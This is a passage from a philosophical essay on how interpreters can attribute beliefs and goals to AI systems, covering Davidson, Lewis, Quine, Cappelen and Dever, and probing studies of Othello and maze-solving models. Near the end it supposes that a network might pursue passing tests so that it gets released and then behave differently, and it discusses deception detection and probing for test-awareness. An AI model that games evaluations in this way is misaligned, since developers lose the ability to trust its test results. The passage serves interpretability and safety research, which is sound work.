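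Goals raise the same problem. Suppose engineers train a factory robot not to injure people. They label simulated episodes as injuries or not, and the robot loses reward for every injury. It learns to avoid a property, again called S, that was present in every episode labelled as an injury and in no other. In a real factory, S no longer coincides with injury. The robot stops its arm before it hits anyone, but it lets solvent fumes build up around a worker and blocks a nurse who is trying to give an injection.

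### True in whose terms?

The principle of charity requires an interpreter to find the agent largely right, but it does not specify which concepts she should use. Suppose the robot sorts 1,000 situations in the factory into those it avoids and those it allows, and its sorting matches our judgement about injury in 960 of them. If the interpreter takes the robot to be judging whether there will be an injury, she has to attribute 40 false beliefs to it. She could instead take it to be judging whether a situation is "gloobish", a word Cappelen and Dever use in a similar example, and apply that word to whatever the robot avoids. The robot is then right all 1,000 times.

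The principle of charity seems to favour interpreting the robot's concept as "gloobish", but an interpreter could explain away any system's errors by inventing a concept to fit them. If she instead uses only the words she already has, she will count the robot as mistaken whenever it correctly applies a concept she lacks.

Truth can be too coarse a test even when both candidate interpretations are in plain English. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a theory on which the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Since snow is white and grass is green, that statement is correct, although the German sentence is about snow. Davidson replied that the mistake would show up elsewhere, for instance when German speakers point at snow and call it "Schnee". He added that a correct interpretation must also hold in circumstances that never arise,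 such as a world where grass is green but snow isn't white.

An interpreter can use both replies with the robot. The first is that S and injury would have differed in some episodes that never took place, although they coincided in every training episode. The second is that someone who understood injury would connect it with pain, doctors and time off work. But the interpreter can test only for differences she has thought of, and she will struggle to think of them if she has no idea what S is.

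### Davidson's case against alien schemes

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argues that we could never have grounds for thinking that others' concepts are radically unlike ours. He associates having a conceptual scheme, or system of categories, with having a language. People who speak different languages share a scheme if someone can translate between them. A wholly alien scheme would therefore belong to a language that we could not translate at all, and Davidson asks what could lead us to call it a language.

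One quick answer is that nothing could show that an activity is speech we can't interpret, because any evidence that we can't interpret it is also evidence that it isn't speech. Davidson accepts this but thinks it needs an argument. He also considers a case where we can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we can't translate Plutonian. To know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian, we would have to translate what he told us he was doing, and we would start to wonder whether our translation was correct.

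His main argument is about what people mean by different schemes. Some think a scheme organises the world or our experience. But organising a closet means arranging the things in it, so a language that organises the world has to pick out things in the world. If it picks out the same things as ours, we can translate much of it.

Others think of a scheme as fitting the evidence. Davidson replies that a theory that fits all possible evidence is a true theory. An alien scheme would then have to be "largely true but not translatable", but he denies that we understand truth independently of translation. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski's test for theories of truth. To pass, a theory must imply, for every sentence of the language, a statement like "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", whose second half translates the sentence quoted in the first. We couldn't write such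 a statement for a language we couldn't translate.

That leaves languages we can translate only in part. Suppose a friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its smaller mast further back. He may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from us. We can ask which is more likely only because we agree with him about so much else. Davidson concludes that when others think differently from us, no general principle or evidence can force us to attribute the difference to their beliefs rather than their concepts.

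The robot, for example, may want to prevent injuries and wrongly believe that the fumes are harmless, or it may want to prevent S and correctly believe that the fumes are not an instance of S.

### How much does the argument rule out?

Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson makes what exists depend on what we can think. He imagined people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never understand general relativity. If they were the only people, there would still be truths beyond their grasp, and any of them who denied this would be wrong. Other possible beings may likewise be able to understand truths that we never could.

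Davidson could reply that we recognise the limits of such people only because we understand both them and relativity. They themselves could not tell a physics lecture from meaningless noise. This is a fair point about evidence, and Davidson puts his conclusion in terms of what we could be in a position to judge. But, as Nagel holds, the lecture is not noise just because they cannot tell the difference.

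The point about evidence is also weaker for machines, because a machine's success can be evidence that it represents something. Cappelen and Dever imagine a map-making system that keeps redesigning its own methods until people can no longer read its maps. If vehicles guided by those maps kept reaching their destinations, we would have good reason to think the maps represented the roads, even if we couldn't translate them. We could start translating by checking which marks went with which roads, but we might not get far.

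Cappelen and Dever give two replies of their own to Davidson. First, we might recognise that an activity is guided by beliefs and desires and sorts objects into categories, yet find that none of our categories sorts them the same way. Second, Davidson's method of interpretation might not apply to an AI system, because the method requires beliefs and desires, or at least rational action, and the system may have none. The second reply shows that the method has limits, but it doesn't show that such a system has alien concepts, since the system may have no concepts at all.

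Davidson allows for partial differences in concepts. He writes that one language may have simple predicates that match nothing in another, and that we can be clear about such failures when they are local enough. The robot example requires only a local failure of this kind. A network that learned from our data and labels, on tasks we chose, is also unlikely to have concepts totally different from ours.

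A partial difference in concepts need not be permanent either. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the language of physics before relativity could not fully express the later concept of mass, yet physicists learned that concept. So even if the argument rules out wholly alien schemes, it does not guarantee that an engineer already has a word for her system's goal.

### Black and white, mine and yours

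Researchers found a small difference of this kind in a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing them on a board of 64 squares. Each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves, without showing it the board, until it almost always predicted legal moves.

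They then looked for the state of the board in the network's internal activity using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a given piece of information from that activity. Their probes classified each square as black, white or empty. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each part of the activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It got about a fifth of the squares wrong. A non-linear probe got fewer than 2 percent wrong. The network seemed to keep track of the board, but in a complicated form.

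In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues relabelled each disc as "mine", belonging to the player about to move, or "yours", belonging to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was right about 99 percent of the time. The labels suit the task because the network predicts moves for both players. The rule for a legal move is the same every turn when stated in terms of "mine" and "yours", whereas the colours swap roles each turn.

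A little algebra shows why the simple probe failed. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Suppose the network stores *m* and *t* separately. A linear probe for colour calculates *am* + *bt* + *k*, where *a*, *b* and *k* are constants, and classifies the disc as black if the total is positive and white if negative.

| Player to move | Disc | *m* | *t* | Colour | Probe's total |
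|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | 1 | 1 | black | *a* + *b* + *k* |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | black | −*a* − *b* + *k* |
| White | mine | 1 | −1 | white | *a* − *b* + *k* |
| Black | yours | −1 | 1 | white | −*a* + *b* + *k* |

Both totals for black discs must be positive and both totals for white discs must be negative, but each pair adds up to 2*k*, which cannot be both positive and negative. No linear probe can therefore be right in all four cases, although the network has all the information needed to work out the colour.

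When a probe fails, the network may lack the information, or the interpreter may have looked for it using the wrong concepts. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that some of the crucial Othello results have since generalised, but they see a wider danger that researchers will project their own concepts onto networks. A successful probe can also be mislabelled. A probe trained on statements marked true or false may instead detect whether experts widely believe them, because truth and expert belief coincide for nearly all the statements used.

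The Othello results don't show that the network had a concept we lack, because "mine" is an ordinary English word and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two sets of labels. They also don't show that the network thinks of itself as a player, since "belongs to the player about to move" fits the same activity equally well. The difference was local, against a background of agreement about squares, discs and turns, as Davidson would have expected. But the researchers resolved it by thinking of the right English word, and if there had been no such word, they would have been left with an unsuccessful linear probe and no obvious next step.

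The choice of words can matter more when the question is about goals. An Othello agent that always plays black in training and learns to win may aim for more black discs than white, or for more of its own discs than its opponent's. If it then has to play white, it will try to lose in the first case and to win in the second. An interpreter who had described the game only in terms of colours might not think to run that test.

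### Borrowing the system's word

If English has no word for what a system tracks, we can try to add one. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two ways to do this. We could define "gloobish" as "having whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes". This is easy, but we learn nothing from it, just as someone who knows no Greek learns nothing by coining a word for whatever the first line of the *Iliad* means. Or we could use "gloobish" for the feature itself, as people use technical terms whose meaning they leave to experts. The word would then mean the same for us as for the system. Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether we can defer to a machine in this way, since deference may involve respecting someone's knowledge.

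They also suggest looking for a concept of ours that resembles the system's or overlaps with it. "A hard blow to a person" might approximate S, as long as we remember where the two differ. But we can borrow the robot's concept or find one close to it only if there is a fact about which property the robot is avoiding, and its behaviour in training fits many properties.

### Lewis's natural properties

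Lewis offered a way to narrow down the possible assignments of beliefs and desires in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). The members of any collection share some property, if only that of belonging to it, but few properties make things genuinely alike. Lewis called the most basic of these perfectly natural, and mass and electric charge are likely examples. Other properties are less natural the more complicated their definitions are in terms of the basic ones. If two assignments fit an agent equally well, the interpreter should prefer the one whose beliefs and desires concern more natural properties.

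A preference for natural concepts works well against contrived rivals. "Injury until the end of 2027, and spilled paint after that" fits every training episode as well as "injury" does, but it is far less natural. The same preference counts against attributing to someone a desire to live for an even number of weeks if they were born on a Monday.

Lewis's preference doesn't always favour the human concept, however. To define injury in physical terms, we would have to say what a living body is and what it means for one to work properly. "A blow above a certain force to something warm" has a much shorter definition and covers most accidents with a robot arm. If S is this concept, Lewis's preference favours it over injury, and an interpreter who follows that preference will correctly expect the robot to ignore the fumes. In CoinRun, the preference would presumably favour moving right over getting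 the coin.

If S is instead some complicated statistic of the robot's camera images, the preference for natural properties favours injury over S. The interpreter then has to suppose that the robot wants to prevent injuries but mistakenly thinks the fumes are harmless. That will seem less and less plausible if no cough, blood test or medical report would ever change the robot's response. Lewis could reply that the assignment with injury then no longer fits, because his interpreter considers what the agent would do on any evidence. He could add that naturalness only decides between assignments that fit. But an engineer has far less information than Lewis's interpreter. Natural properties may also be a poor guide to what training produces, because a statistic that is very complicated to define in physical terms may be easy for a network to learn.

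### Labels, users and the robot's goal

Cappelen and Dever look outside the system to explain its content. A banknote's value depends on how people use it, so examining its threads won't reveal what makes it valuable. Externalists hold that meaning, too, depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. On Saul Kripke's account, for example, "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon because someone gave him that name and later speakers passed it on, each intending to use it for the same man.

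Cappelen and Dever accept theories of this kind but argue that philosophers have tied them too closely to humans. A network never points at anything or intends to use a word as others do, so they propose abstracting from such details until the theory also covers machines. In their example of a loan program called SmartCredit, training replaces the naming ceremony. The program's output is about high risk because people labelled past borrowers as high or low risk, and the program scored well when it matched the labels.

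This still leaves several candidates. If a programmer wrongly labels three safe borrowers as high risk, the output might be about being high risk, or about being either high risk or one of those three people. The scoring rule can matter too. Suppose the program lowers its probability that a borrower is high risk from 0.01 to 0.001, and the borrower is in fact high risk. The penalty rises by less than 2 percent under a squared-error rule, but by half under a logarithmic rule. Now suppose the program is often confidently wrong about bitcoin speculators, and its output is about the simplest property that would give it a good score. Cappelen and Dever suggest that this property could be high risk under the squared-error rule, but "a bitcoin speculator, or a high-risk borrower who isn't one" under the logarithmic rule.

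They choose between such candidates using a version of Williamson's knowledge maximisation centred on the interpreter. It favours the content that gives the most knowledge to the people using the system, not to the system itself, since we use such systems to learn things. If there are many speculators, the bank may learn more by taking the output to cover them. If the bank never lends to speculators anyway, there is some reason to take the output to be about high risk alone, which is a good reason to refuse a loan. Kim (2024), in *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet*, argues that on this theory the outputs of current language models have no meaning.

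The appeal to labels implies that the robot's internal signal is about injury, because people labelled the episodes by looking for injuries. The robot is then wrong about the fumes. But another of Cappelen and Dever's examples counts against inferring a goal from training like this. A bank asks a financial adviser to approve loans so as to improve its finances, and he does so very well. When asked what he looks for in an application, he replies that he looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances. This explains why he looks for a certain feature, but he has not said what the feature is. Similarly, "injury" may explain why training gave the robot its goal without being what the robot avoids.

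Interpreter-centred knowledge maximisation has a different problem. In a workshop where the only accidents are blows, supervisors learn most by taking the robot's signal to be about injury. In a workshop full of solvents, that reading would lead them to think that poisoned workers were safe, so they would do better to take the signal to be about S, if they could grasp what S was. Two identical robots would then have different goals in the two workshops, although each would behave just as the other did if they swapped places. That is tolerable for the meaning of a warning light, which exists to inform people, but an engineer wants to know a robot's goal to predict what it will do when someone moves it.

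Cappelen and Dever designed the theory for a system's outputs and leave its internal states for later work. In their 2024 paper, however, they discuss a rule against AI systems injuring human beings. They argue that engineers cannot give a system exactly that rule if it lacks the concept of injury. Engineers could instead look for a suitable concept among those the system has, by checking whether facts about human flourishing determine the concept's content. The factory robot would probably pass that check, because its labels recorded whether people had been hurt, but it would still ignore the fumes.

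## Does looking inside the network settle what it wants?

The factory robot's behaviour in training cannot show whether it aims to avoid injury or to avoid S, because the two always occurred together. But engineers can read the robot's weights and record its internal activity, which nobody can do with a person. They might hope to find its goal there instead of guessing it from behaviour.

### Keeping a log of thoughts

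Chalmers compares interpreters by the evidence they start from. Davidson's interpreter starts from behaviour, and Lewis's starts from every physical fact about the person being interpreted. Chalmers proposes starting from computational facts, which for a neural network are its structure, weights, internal activity, inputs, outputs and history. He adds relevant facts about the environment because, on the most popular theories, what a state represents depends partly on them.

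His long-term aim is thought logging, in which a second program would use the computational facts about a network to list its beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. The sample log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. Lewis had already suggested a form for the entries, each giving the attitude, its degree, the time and a sentence expressing its content.

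No log of a system's attitudes could be complete, because someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Recording only active attitudes, which a network's current activity carries, and leaving out dormant ones, which its weights store, would keep the log finite. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dormant, for example. But a log made under ordinary conditions would then omit any goal that becomes active only in rare circumstances.

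Researchers have several ways to read a network's internal activity, and these methods work better for beliefs than for goals. In causal tracing, they give a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and scramble the activity for "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answers "Paris". They then restore parts of the original activity to see which parts bring the answer back. By editing those parts of the network, they can make the model say the tower is in Rome and advise tourists to fly there. The new belief seems shallow, because the edited model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

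Another tool, the sparse auto-encoder, describes a network's activity as a short list of features drawn from a very large set. One auto-encoder for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million possible features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and about 100 were active at a time. But knowing which features are active isn't enough to know what the model believes or wants. If the features for killing and for humans are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A feature that is active whenever the model flatters someone may reflect a habit of flattery rather than a goal of flattering people.

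Researchers can train a probe to read a network's beliefs about a board game because they can label the examples with the true positions. To train a probe for goals in the same way, they would need networks whose goals they already knew. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, sometimes with explicit goals, but Chalmers points out that this text often misreports or omits what led to the answer.

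### Why both attitudes must come together again

Suppose a probe finds a state inside the robot that might be a belief or a desire. To decide which, the engineers need a theory of what makes a state a belief or a desire. According to Chalmers, most theories rely on information, use or both. On an information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with, so a neuron that reliably fires at vertical edges represents vertical edges. On a use principle, what a state represents depends on what it leads the system to do. On one classic use principle, a system desires something, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Chalmers thinks this connection is plausibly part of what it is to believe and desire.

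This principle explains desire in terms of belief. Lewis explained both at once, using a technique that Ramsey had devised for scientific theories. We write everything that everyday psychology claims about perceiving, believing, wanting and acting as one long sentence, then replace each mental word with a variable. The result is a claim that there are states *x*, *y* and others such that seeing rain usually causes *x*, *x* and *y* together usually cause the agent to take an umbrella, and so on through the whole theory. If *x* and *y* play these roles, *x* is the belief that it is raining and *y* is the desire to stay dry. An engineer who finds *x* therefore cannot tell that it is a belief by examining *x* alone. She also has to find states that can play the role of desires.

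The fork example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose engineers look inside the agent and find two numbers, *A* and *B*. *A* is 0.8 when the agent's camera shows the coin on the left and −0.8 when it shows the coin on the right. *B* is always 1. The agent turns left if *A* × *B* is positive and right if the product is negative.

| Reading | *A* = 0.8 | *B* = 1 | When the camera shows the coin on the left |
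|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | the coin is probably on the left | the coin is worth getting | the agent goes to the coin on purpose |
| Avoider | the coin is probably on the right | the coin is worth avoiding | the agent goes to the coin by mistake |

The engineers can experiment on these numbers. The agent turns right if they change *A* to −0.8, and also if they change *B* to −1 instead. Both readings predict both results. The reason to favour the seeker reading is that *A* is 0.8 exactly when the coin is on the left, so the agent is always right about the coin on that reading and always wrong on the other. Choosing a reading because it makes the agent's beliefs true is an application of the principle of charity. Assuming that the agent is right is safe when the coin is in plain view, but the same assumption would lead the engineers to misread the internal state of an agent that thinks its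 controls are swapped.

The engineers still learned two things from opening up the agent that an observer who had only seen it turn would not know. Its choice to turn left depends on two separate quantities, so it is not a reflex. Also, only *A* responds to evidence, which makes *A* the better candidate for a belief.

### Four conditions for belief

Friedman and Duede summarise four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 for calling a state inside a language model a belief. Accuracy requires such states to be mostly true on subjects where we would expect the system to be right. Coherence requires them to fit together logically. Uniformity requires the network to represent truth in the same way across different subjects. Use requires the states to help produce the network's output.

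Accuracy and coherence presuppose charity and correspond closely to the two parts of Davidson's principle. Uniformity does not require the system to be right or rational, but it may be too strict. Some philosophers think that people's beliefs are fragmented, so that a person can draw on a belief in one situation but not in another. Use does not require the belief to be true, but we cannot test for it without assuming something about what the agent wants. If a state is the belief that the coin is on the left, it should make an agent seeking the coin turn left and an agent avoiding it turn right. When researchers test a chatbot with factual questions, they usually assume that it is trying to answer correctly.

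The usual way of training a probe also assumes that the model's beliefs are accurate. Researchers record the model's activity as it processes sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", label each sentence true or false, and adjust the probe until its outputs match the labels. Suppose the model has false beliefs about 100 of 1,000 sentences. A probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would match only 900 labels. If another pattern in the activity tracked the truth well enough to match 950, training would favour a probe that read that pattern instead. The method therefore works worst for models with many false beliefs, which are the models an interpreter most needs it for.

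The results so far are mixed. One early probe trained on affirmative sentences failed on sentences containing "not", so it had not found a general signal for truth. Later studies found signals that carry over better to new topics. One of these studies found two signals, one for truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. Friedman and Duede see no consensus on whether language models have beliefs, and they report that Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that models use such signals unclear.

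### Reading a model's map of a maze

Arghal and colleagues used probes to investigate whether an agent's mistakes come from false beliefs. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. It received the whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, its own position and the goal. It was told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time. The grids measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from completely open to mazes without any loops. The agent attempted ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, ten times each.

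The model made worse moves on larger and denser grids. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was not relying on quirks of layout, such as the goal usually being on the right.

The researchers then recorded the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. They trained a probe to classify each square as the agent's position, the goal, a wall, open, or padding that filled smaller grids out to the largest size. A non-linear probe classified roughly 70 percent of squares correctly. On 11 by 11 grids it was right about 75.7 percent of the time, compared with 39.1 percent for a linear probe. The decoded maps usually marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but also marked several neighbouring squares. The square rated most likely for each was, on average, less than two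 steps from the correct one.

These maps became less accurate after the model had reasoned, falling from 75 to 60 percent in one comparison, but the next move became easier to decode. A probe trained to predict the model's next ten moves got the first one right 41.5 percent of the time before the reasoning and 66.5 percent after it. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The model's activity seems to shift from the layout of the grid to the choice of a move.

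To compare actions with beliefs, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each decoded map and checked whether the model had made one of them. The model made one of these moves 82.5 percent of the time. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 57.9 percent over the five grid sizes would have been optimal if the decoded map had been correct.

| Density of walls | Moves optimal on the real grid (%) | Moves optimal on the decoded map (%) | Real mistakes that are optimal on the decoded map (%) |
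|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | no mistakes |
| 0.2 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| 0.4 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| 0.6 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.8 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 47.8 |
| 1.0 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |

They conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures come from an inaccurate or fuzzy picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. It is right to ask whether a failure comes from a false belief or a missing goal, but the figures support the conclusion less well than they seem to.

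### Does the decoded map explain the mistakes?

An error by the probe looks the same as a false belief in the model. Suppose the goal is directly to the model's right, so that only a move to the right is optimal, and the model moves up. If the probe puts the goal one square too high, moving up is optimal on the map it decodes. The model's mistake now seems reasonable, although the model may have known exactly where the goal was. If the decoded map always matched the real grid, none of the model's mistakes would look reasonable, so some inaccuracy in the probe can make the model look more reasonable.

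The real grid predicts the model's moves slightly better than the decoded maps do, which is the opposite of what we should see if the model believed the maps. The model's moves were optimal on the real grid 87 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent on the decoded maps, and the real grid did better at every size and at every density except 0.4. A model that believed the decoded maps would also have had to find many good moves by luck. Arghal and colleagues report in an appendix that, of the moves that made no sense on the decoded map, 86.6 percent were optimal on the real grid for the smallest grids and 61.1 percent for the largest.

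The researchers reply that choosing a single square for the agent and for the goal throws away the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several likely squares for each, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. That may be because the model represented several possible positions. But the test also becomes easier to pass with more candidate squares, since almost any move is optimal for some pair of positions.

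The paper also gives no baseline for the 57.9 percent. In an open area with the goal above and to the right, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so up to half of all moves would look optimal even on a map with the goal in a random place. In a maze without loops, only one move in four is optimal. Chance alone would therefore make more mistakes look optimal on open grids than in mazes, and the figures do fall from 88.4 to 37.4 percent as the walls get denser. The figure for mazes is above one in four, so part of the effect may be real. But a model that avoids walls has fewer than four moves to choose from, which would raise the baseline. A better baseline would pair each mistake with a map decoded from another grid of the same size and density.

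Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the information they had decoded. They used activation patching, which means copying internal activity from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. The copied activity came from runs in which the agent or the goal was in a different place, so that a different move was best. Patching one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 trials. Patching every layer at once changed the move only when it was done at the part of the text that describes the grid or immediately before the answer. In a control where the best move was the same in both runs, patching left the move unchanged in all 144 trials.

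Copying every layer's activity for the whole description of a grid is much like showing the model another grid, so it's no surprise that the model's move changed. The decoded maps came instead from activity at the end of the prompt, and the model can still use the description of the grid after that point. So the experiment does not show that the model acts on the maps, as the condition of use requires. With the Othello network, by contrast, researchers edited the activity for a single square, and the network's moves changed to suit the edited board.

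Finally, the study assumes a goal to test beliefs. The probe's "goal" category finds the square that the prompt labels as the goal, which shows where the model thinks that square is but not whether it wants to get there. The researchers assume from the instructions that the model is trying to reach the square quickly, and they judge moves as optimal on that basis.

In the mazes with two equally short routes, the useless key reduced the model's success rate from 75.5 to 71.4 percent, but it remained unclear whether the model wanted the key or expected to need it. The decoded maps cannot settle this because they have no category for keys or for things worth having.

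### Two objections to looking inside

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack the labelled examples they would need to check any method of reading a model's beliefs and intentions. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the new identity. When other prompts gave it roles such as a secret service agent, it almost always dropped the role once told that it could stop roleplaying. They suspect that the first prompt changed what the model believed about itself, while the others only led it to play a part. If they are right, a researcher who labelled every false claim in these conversations as a lie would train a lie detector on some statements that the model believed.

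Researchers can try to get around this by giving a model a belief, for instance by training it on invented documents that present a false claim as true. But the training does not always work, especially for implausible claims, and the only way to check is with the tests researchers would use for any other belief. They do at least know which belief to test for, which an interpreter usually does not.

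Smith and colleagues also question whether similar behaviour always has a similar internal cause. A chess program that searches many moves ahead may often make discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent can learn to expect this, yet no part of the program has to represent discovered attacks, because the search finds each one separately. A network's tendency to deceive people might be equally hard to find. This is a good reason not to expect a network to contain a representation of every pattern in its behaviour. The problem is less worrying for goals, since an engineer could still find the scores the chess program gives to positions and see that it is trying to win. A trained network may have no such scores, however.

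Friedman and Duede object that researchers who look inside models pay too little attention to how the models behave in different situations. One of their examples is acceptance, which means treating something as true for practical purposes without necessarily believing it. A builder may accept that a rope is weak when lives depend on it, but ignore the possibility when using it to hang up a coat. Acceptances, like beliefs, guide action and are mostly consistent with one another, so a researcher using a probe could easily mistake one for the other. To tell them apart, we have to change what is at stake and see whether the state changes too.

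Internal evidence can also be as ambiguous as behaviour. When the language model Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it appears to choose the last word in advance. Yet after it has chosen "hat", the alternative "cat" still influences how it writes the line. One could conclude that the model does not really intend to end on "hat", because an intention is supposed to settle which word to use. Friedman and Duede reply that sensible people also keep a backup plan open while they carry out their first one.

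They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, where critics have argued that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. We understand what feathers contribute to flight because we have already seen birds fly. Similarly, they recommend first studying a model's behaviour across many kinds of conversation, then using internal methods to explain that behaviour.

This advice about the order of work is sensible, but behaviour alone cannot determine an agent's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even a complete record of an agent's behaviour is compatible with any reward function, so more varied conversations would not by themselves settle the question. Internal evidence can rule out some of these reward functions, as reading Alice's program would show whether she was playing poker to win. Researchers can also combine the two kinds of evidence, for example by changing the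 stakes while a probe is running. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods are worth pursuing, and object mainly to relying on them for most of the answer.

### Is there a fact left to find?

Suppose engineers know everything about a network's behaviour and internal workings, and two assignments of beliefs and goals still fit those facts equally well. Perhaps one is correct and the engineers cannot tell which, or perhaps neither is more correct than the other.

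Quine took the second view of translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that he distinguished indeterminacy from the ordinary difficulty that more than one theory can fit the evidence. Two theories in physics may fit every possible observation, but once we adopt one, we take the physical facts to be as it describes. Quine argued that even after we had settled every physical fact, two translations of a language could still fit equally well, and nothing further would make one of them correct.

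Quine counted only speakers' dispositions to verbal behaviour as relevant to translation. An interpreter of a network can also use its internal workings, so she may be able to choose between interpretations that Quine would have to count as equally good. But several could still fit equally well after she has used all the evidence. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) applies this problem to thought logging. If several sets of beliefs and desires satisfy every constraint on interpretation, there is no single correct log, and its contents depend partly on the designer's choices. The logging program could list every set that fits, or only what those sets have in common. But the seeker and avoider interpretations have little more in common than a prediction that the agent will turn left.

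Davidson accepted that interpretation is indeterminate to some degree but denied that this makes what we interpret any less real. In one of his examples, an interpreter takes the word "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Every sentence that was true stays true. He thought choosing between such schemes was no more troubling than choosing between Fahrenheit and centigrade.

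He took the same view of a woman who calls emeralds blue. We can say that she means green by "blue" or that she is wrong about emeralds. The comparison with temperature is less convincing here, because the two scales never lead us to expect different things, but the two accounts of the woman do until we adjust the other things we attribute to her. Suppose we show her an emerald beside a clear blue sky and ask whether they are the same colour. We would expect her to say no if she uses "blue" for green, and yes if she is wrong about emeralds.

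Dennett accepted that two accounts can tie even when they make different predictions. In his essay *Real Patterns* (1991), he argues that a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than an item-by-item list would, even if the description contains errors. Suppose an agent passes 1,000 forks. A full list of its turns takes 1,000 bits, at one bit per turn. The rule "it goes to the coin" has 80 exceptions, which take about 400 bits to list. A more complicated rule, "it goes to the coin unless that branch is dark", has 50 exceptions, which take about 280 bits. If the second rule takes 120 bits more to state, the two descriptions are equally long. Both patterns are in the data, and Dennett would say there need be no deeper fact about which of them gives the agent's real goal.

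Lewis hoped for a unique solution. He was willing to leave some questions open, such as whether a speaker's word refers to rabbits or to momentary stages of rabbits, but he did not believe that two radically different assignments could both satisfy all the right constraints perfectly. If someone produced two that satisfied every constraint found so far, he would conclude that some constraints were still missing. Lewis is expressing confidence here, not giving an argument. His claim also applies only to perfect fits, and a network whose preferences shift with the wording of a prompt is unlikely to have one.

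### Ties in what has happened and ties in what could happen

Whether a tie is harmless depends on how closely the two assignments match. Some pairs match on everything the agent would do, whatever evidence it received and whatever choices it faced. In one such pair, the first assignment gives Karl a desire for tea and the second gives him a desire for a saucer of mud on a distant planet. Someone who only wants to predict what Karl does in the morning can leave the question open, but someone trying to give him what he wants would care which assignment is right.

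For a network, "everything the agent would do" should include what it would do after further training. Two assignments of beliefs and goals can agree about all the present network's choices and still imply different results from retraining. Engineers who think a robot ignores fumes because of a false belief will expect a chemistry lesson to change its behaviour, while engineers who think it only cares about S will not. Giving the robot that lesson may therefore decide between the two assignments.

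Other assignments of beliefs and goals agree only about the observed choices. Injury and S occurred together in every training episode, and the robot's response to fumes later showed the difference. A network that behaves well in every test may want to help people, or it may want to pass tests so that its developers will release it. Both goals fit the test results but could lead to opposite behaviour after release. There is a fact about what the network would do, so Quine's question does not arise here, and the difficulty is discovering that fact in time.

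Looking inside a network may be most useful for ties of this second sort. Evaluators who want to see what an agent does when it thinks nobody is testing it normally have to convince it that the situation is real. This problem led Ramsey to imagine an experimenter with the power of the Almighty. An engineer who could find the network's internal state for "this is a test" might switch it off and watch what the agent does, without persuading it of anything. She would first have to show that the state responds to evidence and affects the agent's choices as a belief about being tested would. The patching trials with GPT-OSS-20B are a warning that changing a state can make no difference even when the state is easy to read.
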